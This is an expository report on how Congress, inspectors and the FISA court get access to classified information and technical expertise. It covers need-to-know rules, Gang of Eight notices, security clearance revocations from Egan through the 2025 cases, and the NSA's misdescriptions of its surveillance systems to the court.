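The executive's legal case rests on the wording of the 2009 classification order. Presidents issue such orders under their constitutional powers as chief executive and commander in chief. The practical case is that the originating agency knows how it got the information, who already has it and what harm a leak would do.

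But the order is a president's instruction to executive officials, and Congress never voted for it. It explains why an agency official refuses a request, but it is a poor reason for a committee to let someone outside Congress decide which committee staff work on what.

Congress bases its claim on its constitutional duties. It needs classified information to pass laws, fund programs and oversee agencies. Each chamber also makes its own rules. Congressional offices can set their own need-to-know requirements for individual aides, according to the Congressional Research Service. The office knows what an aide is working on, but the agency usually doesn't, so an NSA official can't easily tell whether the aide needs a technical annex to judge a budget request. If the evidence concerns the NSA's own conduct, its officials also have an interest in who reads it.

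The law on covert action generally requires the president to keep the intelligence committees fully and currently informed, as the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* explains. The law does not settle the dispute over which aides may help the committees.

Who decides whether someone needs to know a secret usually depends on who has the document. An agency can refuse access until it hands the document over. Once a committee has it, the committee's rules apply, along with any informal agreement its leaders have made with executive officials.

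The House Intelligence Committee's *Rules of the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* put Congress's position into practice. For special access programs and similarly restricted material, the committee's chair decides which staff need to know. But if the executive branch asks in writing for limits on who sees certain information, the chair can agree to restrict both members and staff. The chair must consult the committee's senior minority member but does not need that member's consent. A minority aide could therefore lose access because an agency wrote to the chair, even if the agency never refused the aide directly.

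### From two committees to four people

The executive branch can also restrict access before any aide requests it. It normally reports intelligence activities to the full House and Senate intelligence committees, but it can limit reports on the most sensitive ones to a much smaller group.

The best-known restriction concerns covert action, operations to influence events abroad while hiding the US government's role. The president must approve each operation in a written finding and normally report it to both congressional intelligence committees beforehand. In extraordinary circumstances affecting vital national interests, the president may instead tell only the "Gang of Eight", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018). The eight are the Speaker of the House, the House minority leader, the Senate majority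 and minority leaders, and the chair and senior minority-party member of each intelligence committee.

In 1980 Congress replaced an earlier reporting law with one that confined covert action reports to the two intelligence committees and let presidents limit advance notice further, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). So lawmakers have accepted that some secrets should at first go to very few people.

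Congress later required the president to give written reasons for restricting a notice. The other members of the intelligence committees must be told that the restricted notice exists and given a general description of it, according to Brookings (2020). Within 180 days, the president must either give all committee members access or submit a new statement explaining why the restriction is still essential. Under the text in the US Code (2010), each new statement starts another 180 days, so a president can deny most committee members access indefinitely by submitting one about twice a year.

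The exception lists members of Congress but does not provide for their aides. A president who relies on it can tell the eight leaders about an operation without briefing anyone who could help them assess it.

For sensitive activities other than covert action, the executive branch sometimes tells only the "Four Corners", the two senior members of each intelligence committee. No statute establishes this custom, so the 180-day review does not apply. In some cases, telling only these four can still satisfy the legal duty to report.

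A test of an AI model's hacking skills is not in itself a covert action, so the president could not normally use the 1980 exception to limit the results to eight people. But if an agency thought the results would reveal an intelligence source or method, it might try to share them with only four people.

### Whether a member can bring an aide

The House Intelligence and Armed Services Committees handle the classified material they hold very differently. The table compares the Intelligence Committee's rules with the *Rules of the Committee on Armed Services* (2026).

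| Question | House Intelligence | House Armed Services |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can a House member from outside the committee read a document? | Usually only if the committee votes to allow it | Yes, on request, with a need-to-know |
| Can that member attend a closed hearing? | Usually only if the committee votes to allow it | Yes, without taking part, unless the full House votes otherwise |
| Can a member bring a personal aide? | The committee decides for members from outside | Committee members can each name one for closed hearings, with the chair's approval |
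| Do the rules give the executive branch a formal role? | Yes | No |

A member who wants to read something held by the Intelligence Committee must explain in writing exactly why she needs it. Before voting, the committee must consult the Director of National Intelligence and consider how sensitive the information is, how likely it is to leak and whether the subject falls within her responsibilities. It can refuse, or give her the information in another form, such as a briefing. If she objects, the same committee votes again. When it grants access, it is supposed to leave out special access programs and similarly restricted material. It also keeps any notes she takes.

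The leaders of other House committees can get in more easily, because the intelligence chair can admit them, and one cleared aide from each party's committee staff, without a committee vote. An AI specialist on the staff of the House Science Committee might get in this way, but a specialist in an ordinary member's office could not.

The Armed Services Committee's arrangement lets personal aides attend closed hearings but not closed briefings, so they will not be present if an agency briefs the committee on an AI test instead of testifying about it. The committee can also exclude aides from a particular hearing on national security grounds.

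Even a personal aide who gets into the hearing can do little during the questioning. Only members and committee staff may sit on or behind the dais, so the aide can't lean forward and suggest a follow-up question. Members generally have five minutes each, including the witness's answers. The aide is most useful beforehand, when he can read the documents and draft the questions.

The committees differ partly because the Intelligence Committee oversees covert action and the agencies' most sensitive sources, while much of what the Armed Services Committee receives is less restricted. But both could receive evidence about AI and cyber operations, and a member's chance of getting expert help might depend on which committee the agency chose to tell. Both committees will have to adopt new rules when the next Congress begins in January 2027.

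### Senator Rockefeller's letter

In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat, had to judge a secret program without any staff. In October 2001 President George W. Bush had authorized the NSA to intercept international calls and emails that it linked to al-Qaeda, without orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The wider program also collected metadata (records of who contacted whom and when) in bulk. A year later, 13 of the 15 members of the Senate Intelligence Committee still knew nothing about the program, as Adler, Ekberg and colleagues recount in *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller's Service on the Senate Select Committee* (2014). The memorandum relies partly on the memories of Rockefeller and his staff, but it also reprints most of a letter he wrote.

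Rockefeller became the committee's vice chairman in January 2003. On July 17 he attended a briefing on the program with Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, their House counterparts, and the directors of the CIA and the NSA. UPI (2005) reported that his staff later described this as his first briefing, but the memorandum records an earlier one in January.

He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney the same day, after speaking to the committee's Democratic staff director without revealing what the briefing had covered. He wrote the letter by hand. According to a book by the journalist James Risen, which the memorandum quotes, officials had told him he had to write it himself.

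Rockefeller told Cheney that the activities raised "profound oversight issues", but Cheney never replied. Rockefeller had explained that he could not resolve these issues because he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". Unable to consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". The briefing had also reminded him of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search large collections of data for signs of terrorism, which added to his concern about where surveillance was heading.

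On his own, Rockefeller could see that the program had serious implications for privacy and for Congress's role, compare it with another controversial project, and tell that the briefing had left important questions open. But he could not judge whether the program was legal, which depended on how surveillance law applied in wartime, or check how well the NSA's systems separated suspects' communications from everyone else's.

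Events at the Justice Department suggest how much a lawyer could have helped. In the fall of 2003, Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the office that gives the executive branch legal advice, began to re-examine the program. He rejected an earlier argument that a key limit in surveillance law did not apply to wartime operations. He found a different legal basis for intercepting the content of messages but questioned part of the metadata collection. In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify that the program was legal. Nine days after the dispute peaked, Bush withdrew the NSA's authority to collect internet metadata in bulk. The NSA resumed collecting email metadata in July, with the surveillance court's approval.

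Goldsmith had both legal training and the department's secret legal opinions. A Senate lawyer who had attended the July briefing but could not read those opinions might have missed the problem. The committee was still asking for the opinions in 2007.

The White House's legal basis for keeping the program from the rest of the committee is also doubtful. The program collected intelligence, so the exception for covert action may not have covered it.

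### What the briefings were worth

People who took part in the briefings later disagreed about what had happened in them. Roberts said he had heard no objection from Rockefeller in nearly three years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying*. Cheney said that nobody had objected in the meetings and that Rockefeller had written the letter to protect himself, according to The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A 'CYA'*. The letter shows that Rockefeller raised concerns in writing on the day of the briefing, but not what he said in the room.

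Tom Daschle, who led the Senate Democrats at the time, said his own briefings left out important facts. Officials did not let him take notes, bring staff or discuss what he had heard. "You don't even know what questions to ask," he told Newsweek, in an interview that Kalven quoted in *CNN's Ensor suggested Rockefeller was disingenuous in criticism of administration briefings* (2006). The restrictions also made the later disagreements hard to resolve, since members had few notes and no aides who could confirm what officials had told them.

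The administration nevertheless used the briefings to defend the program. According to a draft report by the NSA's inspector general, the agency's director, Michael Hayden, decided to continue the program in March 2004 partly because the members he had briefed the day before supported it. After the New York Times revealed the program in December 2005, Hayden and other officials argued that it had Congress's full support. Rockefeller released his letter four days after the story appeared, once Hayden had confirmed that the letter contained nothing classified.

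The White House then slowly widened access. In March 2006 it agreed to admit five more members of the Senate committee and three staff, and in May it agreed to brief all the members. Two of the three staff were Republicans and one was a Democrat, according to Rockefeller's speech *NSA Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2006). The Democrats' committee lawyer did not get access, even though the main dispute was about the law.

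Admitting three aides did not give the committee the evidence it wanted. In May 2006 Rockefeller sent the administration a list of 54 requests, including one for the president's written authorizations. By September he had received none of the documents, and officials were still briefing the committee with charts and slides. He also could not find out how many terrorists the program had helped to identify or arrest. A technical expert could have asked better questions about the slides but could not have checked them against the original records.

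### Whether the risk of leaks justifies excluding aides

According to Rockefeller, administration officials said the program was too sensitive to share with more members of Congress. This argument has some merit, because anyone who learns a secret can reveal it, deliberately or by accident, and a leak is easier to trace when fewer people know the secret. If the secret is a raid planned for the next day, a leak could get people killed, and an expert would have little time to help.

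The argument is much weaker for a program that ran for years. Rockefeller pointed out that the White House had given only three committee staff access to the program, but well over a thousand executive branch employees. Adding a lawyer and an engineer to a list that long would have increased the risk only slightly, unless congressional aides were far more likely to leak than officials. He also said the committee routinely protected more sensitive secrets.

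The program became public before the White House admitted any of the committee's staff, so excluding them weakened oversight without keeping the program secret. Aides might still have disclosed it if they had been admitted earlier.

Briefing a few leaders without their staff still has some value, because they learn that a program exists and can object to its purpose or ask for a wider briefing. But they cannot properly check legal or technical claims they don't understand, and officials may later cite their silence as approval.

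For a complex program that lasts more than a few months, there is therefore a stronger case for admitting at least one independent lawyer or technical specialist than for admitting none. The 180-day review of covert action notices would be a natural time to admit one, but the law requires the president to reconsider only whether the other committee members should have access.

The same reasoning applies to a classified AI test. An agency may have good reason to restrict a report that describes how to break into a particular network, but the members who receive it will usually need someone who can check how the agency ran the test. If the test is already over, the agency can't easily claim it has no time to give that person access.

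## Refusing and revoking clearances

An agency does not need to argue about need-to-know if the expert has no clearance. The executive branch can refuse or revoke a clearance, and judges rarely examine its reasons. An expert who loses a clearance loses access to nearly all classified material and may also lose his job.

### What the Supreme Court decided in Egan

The leading case on this power concerns Thomas Egan, a laborer at a Navy submarine refit yard in Bremerton, Washington, whose job required a clearance. The Navy refused him one after finding convictions for assault and gun offenses, some of which he had not disclosed, and then dismissed him. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. The Supreme Court had to decide whether the board could examine the Navy's reasons for refusing the clearance.

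In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review whether the Navy was right to deny Egan a clearance. The board could check whether his job really required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied him one and whether it could have moved him to other work. Justice Blackmun reasoned that the president's power to control secrets comes from the Constitution and so exists even without a law from Congress. He also thought an outside board was poorly placed to second-guess clearance decisions, because they are predictions about what someone will do. He added that nobody has a right to a clearance and that officials in doubt should lean toward refusing.

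The three dissenters, in an opinion by Justice White, accepted that the government has a compelling interest in protecting its secrets. But they argued that the civil service laws already entitled Egan to a hearing on the reasons for his dismissal, under a procedure that would keep sensitive information safe.

Executive officials often cite *Egan* as if it gave the president unchecked control. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, disputed that reading after reviewing more than 180 later decisions for the Law Library of Congress. He pointed out that the case began as a question about what Congress had intended, and that the Court strayed from that question when it discussed presidential power. The Court still wrote that judges usually defer to the executive on national security "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". The Federation of American Scientists has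 also stressed this limit. Congress could therefore probably set standards for revoking clearances and let judges enforce them. How far it could go is unsettled, because Blackmun traced the president's power to the Constitution.

### Claims that a refusal was unconstitutional

In *Egan*, the Court did not decide whether judges can hear constitutional challenges to clearance decisions. Later in 1988, in *Webster v. Doe*, it let a gay man fired by the CIA pursue constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly barred them. But that case was about a job, and the Court has never settled whether the same rule applies to clearances. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* calls the issue a recurring source of confusion.

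Lower courts have often distinguished between how an agency makes its decisions and whether a particular decision was right. In 1993 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, held that judges could consider a constitutional challenge to a Defense Department questionnaire used in clearance investigations. Judges are much less willing to ask whether an agency's stated reason for refusing one person a clearance was its real reason.

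Courts generally won't review the merits of a decision to revoke a clearance, which can make retaliation almost impossible to prove. Abdel Moniem El-Ganayni, a physicist, worked at a Pennsylvania laboratory that designs reactors for the Navy until the Energy Department revoked his clearance in 2008. He said the department was punishing him for his Muslim faith and for criticizing the FBI and the Iraq war. In 2010 a federal appeals court agreed that it could hear his constitutional claims. He still lost, because testing the department's reasons would have meant reviewing the revocation itself. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit rejected an FBI agent's constitutional claims over a revoked clearance, partly for a similar reason.

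An expert who suspects retaliation has a better chance in court if he can show that the agency didn't follow a fair procedure. He will probably lose if it followed all the steps and gave a plausible reason.

### The ethics inquiry that could not see the evidence

The White House has also stopped the executive branch's own investigators by controlling access. In early 2006 the Justice Department's ethics office, the Office of Professional Responsibility, began examining whether department lawyers had behaved properly in approving the NSA surveillance program that Rockefeller had questioned. Its investigators needed to know how the program worked and what legal advice the lawyers had given.

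In May 2006 H. Marshall Jarrett, who ran the office, wrote to Representative Maurice Hinchey, a New York Democrat who had asked for the inquiry. Jarrett said his office had been requesting clearances since January and officials had now refused them. He had closed the investigation, he said, because it could not continue without them. He called them clearances, but his staff in effect needed to be read in to this one program. The office had handled highly classified investigations before.

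In July Attorney General Alberto Gonzales told the Senate Judiciary Committee that President Bush had made the decision himself. Gonzales cited the risk of leaks and said the president had strictly limited access for people who did not help run the program.

Jarrett's memos to the department's leaders, which became public that month, make this explanation less convincing. He listed other people who had received access for non-operational work, including a large team of lawyers and FBI agents investigating who had leaked the program to the press, lawyers defending the program in court, and the members of a civil liberties board.

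These documents show that the president who had authorized the program blocked an inquiry into the lawyers who had approved it, but not why. He may have sincerely worried about leaks. The investigators received their clearances and reopened the inquiry in November 2007, soon after Michael Mukasey replaced Gonzales, so it is unlikely that anyone had ever seriously doubted their trustworthiness.

### Oppenheimer and the hydrogen bomb

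The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer lost his clearance after giving the government technical advice that many officials disliked. He had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs. From 1947 to 1952 he chaired the committee of scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. In 1949 the committee advised against a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, but President Truman went ahead.

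Oppenheimer was still a consultant to the commission in November 1953, when William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The commission suspended his clearance in December, and a three-person board held a hearing the following spring. The commission's lawyer could use classified files, while Oppenheimer's lawyers had no clearances and had to leave the room when secret matters came up. The FBI also listened to his conversations with his lawyers and sent reports to the commission.

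The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. It cited ordinary security concerns, including his many communist associates and his admission that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. But it also criticized his conduct over the hydrogen bomb, including his lack of enthusiasm for it. The commissioners upheld the result by four votes to one on June 29, 1954, the day before his consulting contract expired. As the physicist Isidor Rabi had told the hearing, the commission could have stopped consulting Oppenheimer if it no longer wanted his advice.

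The majority of the commissioners denied attaching any importance to Oppenheimer's opinions on the hydrogen bomb. The board's report makes it hard to believe that those opinions did not affect the case, though his lie to security officers would have troubled any adjudicator. In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision. She found that the process was flawed and broke the commission's own rules, and that evidence of bias had emerged over time.

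His testimony also shows why an adviser needs current evidence. He told the board that a new design in 1951 was so good technically that he could no longer argue against pursuing the weapon. Without a clearance he could not have seen that design, and might have kept basing his advice on an older, worse one.

### The revocations of 2025

President Trump took clearances away from many people in 2025, often by naming them in public. In February he told agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at Covington & Burling who had assisted Jack Smith, the special counsel who had prosecuted him (White House, *Suspension of Security Clearances and Evaluation of Government Contracts*, 2025). In March he listed 15 people who were to lose their clearances or access to classified information, including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and two prosecutors who had brought cases against Trump or his business (White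 House, *Rescinding Security Clearances and Access to Classified Information from Specified Individuals*, 2025). The only reason he gave was that their access was "no longer in the national interest". Most of the 15 had opposed, investigated or testified against him, so retaliation is a reasonable inference.

On August 19, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, published a memo revoking the clearances of 37 current and former officials. She said she was acting at Trump's direction and accused the officials of harmful conduct, including politicizing intelligence, failing to protect secrets and applying poor analytical standards, but gave no evidence, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration revokes security clearances of 37 current and former government officials* (2025). House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2025) noted that the memo accused the 37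 of "some or all" of this conduct, so readers could not tell what each official was accused of.

The list did include a Senate aide, Maher Bitar. The Hill's *Gabbard strips security clearances of 37 intelligence officials* reported that he had returned to the office of Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, after working in the Biden White House. JNS's *Trump admin revokes security clearance for 37 intelligence professionals* described him as Schiff's chief counsel and national security adviser. A second aide, Thomas West, worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, according to The Washington Times (2025). That article was partly produced by an AI tool, so it would be weak evidence alone, but the House Democrats also told Gabbard that at least two of the 37 were congressional staff.

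The Washington Examiner's *Trump yanks security clearances from 37 intelligence officials* reported that Gabbard's memo purported to end any government employment the 37 held. But she does not employ Senate staff, and the House Democrats described the two aides as still employed nearly three weeks later. The aides could still advise senators on unclassified matters. Schiff could put someone else forward for a clearance, but at the average pace for Top Secret at the time, a new applicant who started on the day of the memo would have waited until late March 2026.

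The list also included Vinh Nguyen, a senior NSA data scientist. He lost both his clearance and his job, according to Barnes and Haberman of the New York Times. He had been the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Vinh Nguyen*, and the House Democrats wrote that one of the 37 had been leading the agency's work on AI. The NSA's acting director, William Hartman, asked Gabbard to spare him, but she refused, according to WMAL's *NSA Boss Tried to Save Scientist From Clearance Purge* (2025), which relayed another New York Times report.

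There is no public evidence that Gabbard removed Nguyen because of anything he had said about AI. A more likely reason is his work on the 2017 intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the US election, an assessment Gabbard considered fraudulent. Barnes and Haberman reported that an article mentioning his role had circulated shortly before his removal, and that a Trump official had promoted the article.

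Bitar's case is harder to interpret. The Washington Times cited unnamed intelligence sources who said he attended a 2016 meeting connected with the same assessment. He had also worked for Schiff during Trump's first impeachment, and the activist Laura Loomer had publicly complained that he still held a clearance. Any of these could have been the reason he lost it, and none proves that Gabbard wanted to stop him from helping a senator question her agencies.

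If Gabbard could prove that particular officials had falsified intelligence, revoking their clearances would be reasonable. The House Democrats asked her for the evidence against each person, the procedure she had followed and whether anyone could appeal. They also asked whether she had considered that publishing the names might expose people working undercover, since one of the 37 was reportedly an undercover CIA officer. Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the revocations an abuse of the process. He had already introduced a bipartisan bill requiring clearance decisions to rest only on established criteria, according to his office's *Statement of Senate Intel Vice Chairman On Director Gabbard’s Abuse and Politicization* (2025).

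Gabbard announced her resignation in May 2026, but her departure did not in itself restore anyone's clearance.

### The lawsuits

Mark Zaid, one of the 15 people Trump named in March 2025, is a lawyer who represents intelligence officers and whistleblowers, and some of his cases require classified information. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), a news outlet reported that Trump planned to target him. The next month Gabbard announced on social media that she had revoked his clearance, and on March 22 the president issued the memorandum naming him.

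Zaid sued in May 2025, and on December 23 Judge Amir Ali blocked the government from enforcing the memorandum against him, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*. Ali accepted that judges cannot second-guess a prediction that someone is a security risk, but he held that they can examine how the government revoked a clearance. The government had given Zaid no individual process. Ali found it likely that Trump had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Zaid for representing clients opposed to the government, and that the government had denied Zaid due process.

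This was a preliminary ruling about which claims were likely to succeed, and a final judgment could differ. It also protects only Zaid (Cappelletti 2025, *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*). The government restored his clearance but left open the possibility that agencies could revoke it again themselves, according to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*.

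Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey brought similar cases after Trump issued orders suspending their lawyers' clearances and restricting the firms' dealings with the government. All four firms won in district court, according to States United Democracy Center's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Judge Howell (2025) wrote in the first ruling, *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, that no earlier president had issued orders like the one against Perkins Coie. The four rulings are stronger evidence of retaliation than the preliminary ruling for Zaid because they are final judgments, although the government has appealed.

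On March 2, 2026, the Justice Department told the D.C. Circuit that it would drop its appeals in the law-firm cases, but then decided to continue them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. By March 6 the department had filed its *Brief for Appellants* (2026), which covered all four cases.

Three judges heard the law firms' cases and Zaid's on May 14. The government's lawyer argued that courts cannot review the president's decision to revoke a clearance, whatever the reason, even if it is the holder's race or religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*. Paul Clement, for the firms, replied that the orders had suspended the clearances of every member of a firm, including people about to serve as military reserve officers, without considering anyone individually.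 According to the Texas Lawbook, he argued that nothing like this had happened since the modern clearance process began after World War II.

The judges also asked how national security differs from the "national interest", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges*. The wording matters because *Egan* rests on the difficulty of predicting whether someone will endanger secrets. A president could decide that a critic's access is against the national interest without predicting this.

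Clearances may be the government's best issue in its effort to revive President Trump's orders against law firms. Neomi Rao, one of the judges, questioned whether precedent allows the court to resolve the dispute over clearances, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*. The court could therefore let the president suspend the firms' clearances but strike down the rest of the orders.

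Observers expected a decision within weeks of the hearing, but the court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Any ruling would appear on the docket for case 25-5241, the first of the law-firm appeals. In August 2026 the American Bar Association's separate challenge to the law-firm orders was still in district court, and Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said he would sue to regain his clearance, according to Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026).

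A victory for Zaid might not help other experts much. If he wins because he received no individual process, an agency could give the next person notice and a hearing, then revoke the clearance anyway. That person would then face the problem that made El-Ganayni lose.

### Whether the executive should have the last word

Presidents have good reasons to want the final decision on clearances. They are responsible for protecting the secrets, and if a leak exposes a source, the judge who restored the leaker's clearance will not have to repair the damage. People with clearances have done serious harm. Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a very large number of NSA documents in 2013. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman, posted classified documents online for months before his arrest in 2023, and an Air Force inquiry found that members of his unit had seen warning signs and failed to report them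 properly. If someone had cut off his access at the first warning, he would have leaked much less.

Judges are also badly placed to predict who will leak. The evidence may be thin or come from a source the government cannot reveal in court, and a hearing could alert a real spy to what investigators know. Although a mistaken refusal can ruin someone's career, clearing the wrong person can get people killed.

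These are strong arguments for deferring to an official who has looked at one person's file and judged that person a risk. They are much weaker grounds for suspending everyone at a law firm, because nobody assessed those lawyers individually. They also don't explain the 2006 refusal, which was not about the investigators' reliability. And if the president could revoke a clearance over an unpaid bribe, the rule would shield him even when he was not protecting secrets.

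Critics reply that executive control lets the people under scrutiny remove those best able to question them. The 2006 inquiry is the clearest example, because the refusal of clearances stopped it completely. In 2025 the administration revoked the clearances of at least two aides to senators who oversee it. Whatever the motive, those senators lost cleared advisers. The House Democrats said this raised serious concerns about the separation of powers, but no court seems to have decided whether the president may revoke a congressional aide's clearance in this way.

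Experts who lose their clearances keep what they already know. Critics warned that Gabbard's revocations would hamper a criminal investigation of John Brennan, a former CIA director, by affecting witnesses. A senior intelligence official replied in Axios' *Own goal* (2025) that a clearance only gives someone "the ability to see new material". Existing knowledge may be enough for a witness describing events in 2016, but not for an aide who has to judge a classified test of this month's AI model. Without a clearance, he could explain how such tests usually work but could not read the logs.

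Revocations may also affect experts who keep their clearances. The House Democrats warned of a chilling effect on intelligence staff. An AI specialist whose career depends on a clearance might hesitate to tell a senator that an agency had run a test badly. No one has measured how often this happens.

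## How oversight bodies obtain technical expertise

The judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court misunderstood some of the NSA's largest programs for years, even though they need no clearance and can order the government to explain the surveillance they approve. The court's declassified opinions from 2009 and 2011 describe how this happened and are unusually good evidence of what can go wrong when an overseer has to rely on an agency's own account of its technology.

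### The phone records

In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court began letting the NSA collect phone records in bulk. The records showed who had called whom and when, but not what they said, and nearly all of them concerned people whom nobody was investigating. That would ordinarily have been reason enough to refuse, according to the court's *Order* (2009). The court agreed partly because the NSA promised strict limits, most importantly that analysts could search the records for a phone number only if specific facts gave them reason to suspect a link to terrorism.

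The NSA also kept an "alert list" of phone numbers. Every day it compared the list with the incoming records and told its counterterrorism staff about any matches. In August 2006 it told the court that the list contained 3,980 numbers, all of which had met the standard or were in direct contact with a number that had. In January 2009 the list contained 17,835 numbers, and the NSA had approved only 1,935 of them. It had been checking thousands of unapproved numbers against Americans' phone records since the program began.

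The NSA explained that some of its staff thought the limits applied only after the records reached a particular database. The court replied that this reading "strains credulity". The false description came from an NSA lawyer, who had asked colleagues to check that everything in his draft was true. Colleagues who knew the description was wrong did not correct it, and a similar version appeared in every report to the court until December 2008. The lawyers and the technical staff were using the same words to mean different things, and the agency admitted that no one fully understood the system.

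The problem came to light in January 2009, after Justice Department lawyers asked about the alert list at an NSA briefing. The department notified the court on January 15, and the NSA's director ordered a technical review of the whole system. About five weeks later, reviewers found a second tool that had been searching the records for unapproved numbers since May 2006.

Earlier fixes had not worked well either. Thirty-one analysts searched the records for 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers in April 2008 without realizing which data they were searching. The NSA retrained them and changed the software so that analysts had to switch on access to the phone records. Two analysts then searched for another 280 unapproved numbers.

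In its reply to the court, the U.S. government (2009) conceded that its descriptions had been inaccurate but asked the court to leave its order unchanged. The court let the NSA keep collecting records but barred it from searching them for intelligence without permission in each case, except to deal with an imminent threat to life. The court also required a sworn statement that any technical fixes had passed tests. Homan and Kincaid (2014) write that the NSA reported more mishandling of data in September 2009, after the review had ended.

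### The internet traffic

The second case concerned Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The NSA got most of these communications from internet companies but intercepted about 9 percent in transit across the internet, a method it called upstream collection.

The judges believed that upstream collection picked up individual messages to, from or about a target. In May 2011 the government told them that the NSA's equipment captured "transactions", which could contain several messages. If one message in a transaction mentioned a target's email address, the NSA collected the whole transaction, even if the other messages were between Americans with no connection to the target. The NSA had done this since before the court first approved the program in 2008.

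In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2011), the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court wrote that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major program for the third time in less than three years. Besides phone records, the NSA had been collecting internet metadata since 2004, and virtually every record included something the court had not authorized. The agency discovered this only during another technical review in 2009.

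In 2011 the court questioned the government for four months, and its staff sent follow-up questions. The NSA eventually examined a random sample of 50,440 of the 13.25 million transactions it had intercepted in six months. The sample contained 5,081 bundles of messages, 10 of which included at least one message sent entirely within the United States. That rate implies about 2,600 such bundles in six months. Allowing for sampling error, the NSA estimated between 996 and 4,965, or roughly 2,000 to 10,000 a year.

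But the NSA had looked for domestic messages only in the bundles, not in the single messages that made up the other 90 percent of the sample. When the court objected, the NSA argued that domestic messages should be no more common among single messages than in the bundles. The court therefore applied the rate for bundles, 0.197 percent, to about 11.9 million single messages. That gave about 23,000 domestic messages in six months, or as many as 46,000 a year, several times the NSA's original estimate.

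The judge and his staff spotted an important gap in a statistical study, apparently without their own statistician. But they depended on the NSA for the data. NSA statisticians had randomized the transactions and chosen the sample size, as the U.S. government explained in its August 2011 submission, and NSA staff had classified the results. The court's figure for single messages also relied on the NSA's argument about how common domestic messages were. An independent statistician could have asked the agency to measure this by checking a few thousand single messages.

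In October 2011 Judge John Bates ruled that the NSA's rules for handling bundles of messages violated both the surveillance law and the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. The next month the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2011) approved revised rules. According to *Some newly declass'd FISA Court stuff from the 2011 Bates MCT/702 case* (Savage, 2017), the NSA never properly implemented them, and in 2017 it decided to stop collecting messages that were merely about a target. The court had no engineers to check whether the revised rules were working.

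### Whether an expert would have noticed sooner

An independent network engineer could plausibly have uncovered the upstream problem in 2008. Engineers know that a message differs from a unit of internet traffic, so one might have asked exactly what the equipment captured. The engineer could have asked this without access to the NSA's systems, but would have needed an honest and well-informed answer.

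The problem with the alert list would have been harder to catch on paper because the NSA's description was clear and plausible, but wrong. An engineer who read only the court's file would have read that every number met the standard. Catching this kind of error depends more on access to the system than on exceptional technical skill, since someone who could inspect the list itself could have counted the approved and unapproved numbers, perhaps in an afternoon.

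An outside expert might still have taken months to learn systems that the NSA's own staff did not fully understand. The court's lawyers asked good questions once the court knew something was wrong, so experts would have helped most before anyone suspected a problem. Overseers are least likely to call in experts at that stage.

### The surveillance court's outside advisers

In 2015 Congress required the presiding judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and its appeals court to choose a list of outside advisers, known as amici curiae, or friends of the court. The judges can consider names from any source. The advisers must be eligible to see classified information, so in practice the executive branch must clear them.

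In its *Order Appointing Amicus Curiae and Briefing Order* (2016), the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, an appeals court, appointed an adviser for one case, listed the documents the adviser needed and told the clerk to provide them. Justice Department security staff helped the adviser handle the classified material, and the adviser counted as court personnel under the security rules.

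Under the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, an adviser to the court can see whatever the court considers relevant to the assignment. But access to classified material must be consistent with national security, and the government does not have to hand over privileged information. The court may pay its advisers.

In April 2024, Congress amended the law to require the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to normally appoint an adviser when it reviews the government's Section 702 procedures. The court should, if possible, choose someone who knows both privacy and intelligence collection. But the amendments also limited advisers to "the specific issues identified by the court". If the court appoints an adviser for a Section 702 review, it generally has to rule within 60 days.

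According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, reformers wanted advisers to see everything the FISA court sees and to be able to appeal its decisions. Congress granted neither request.

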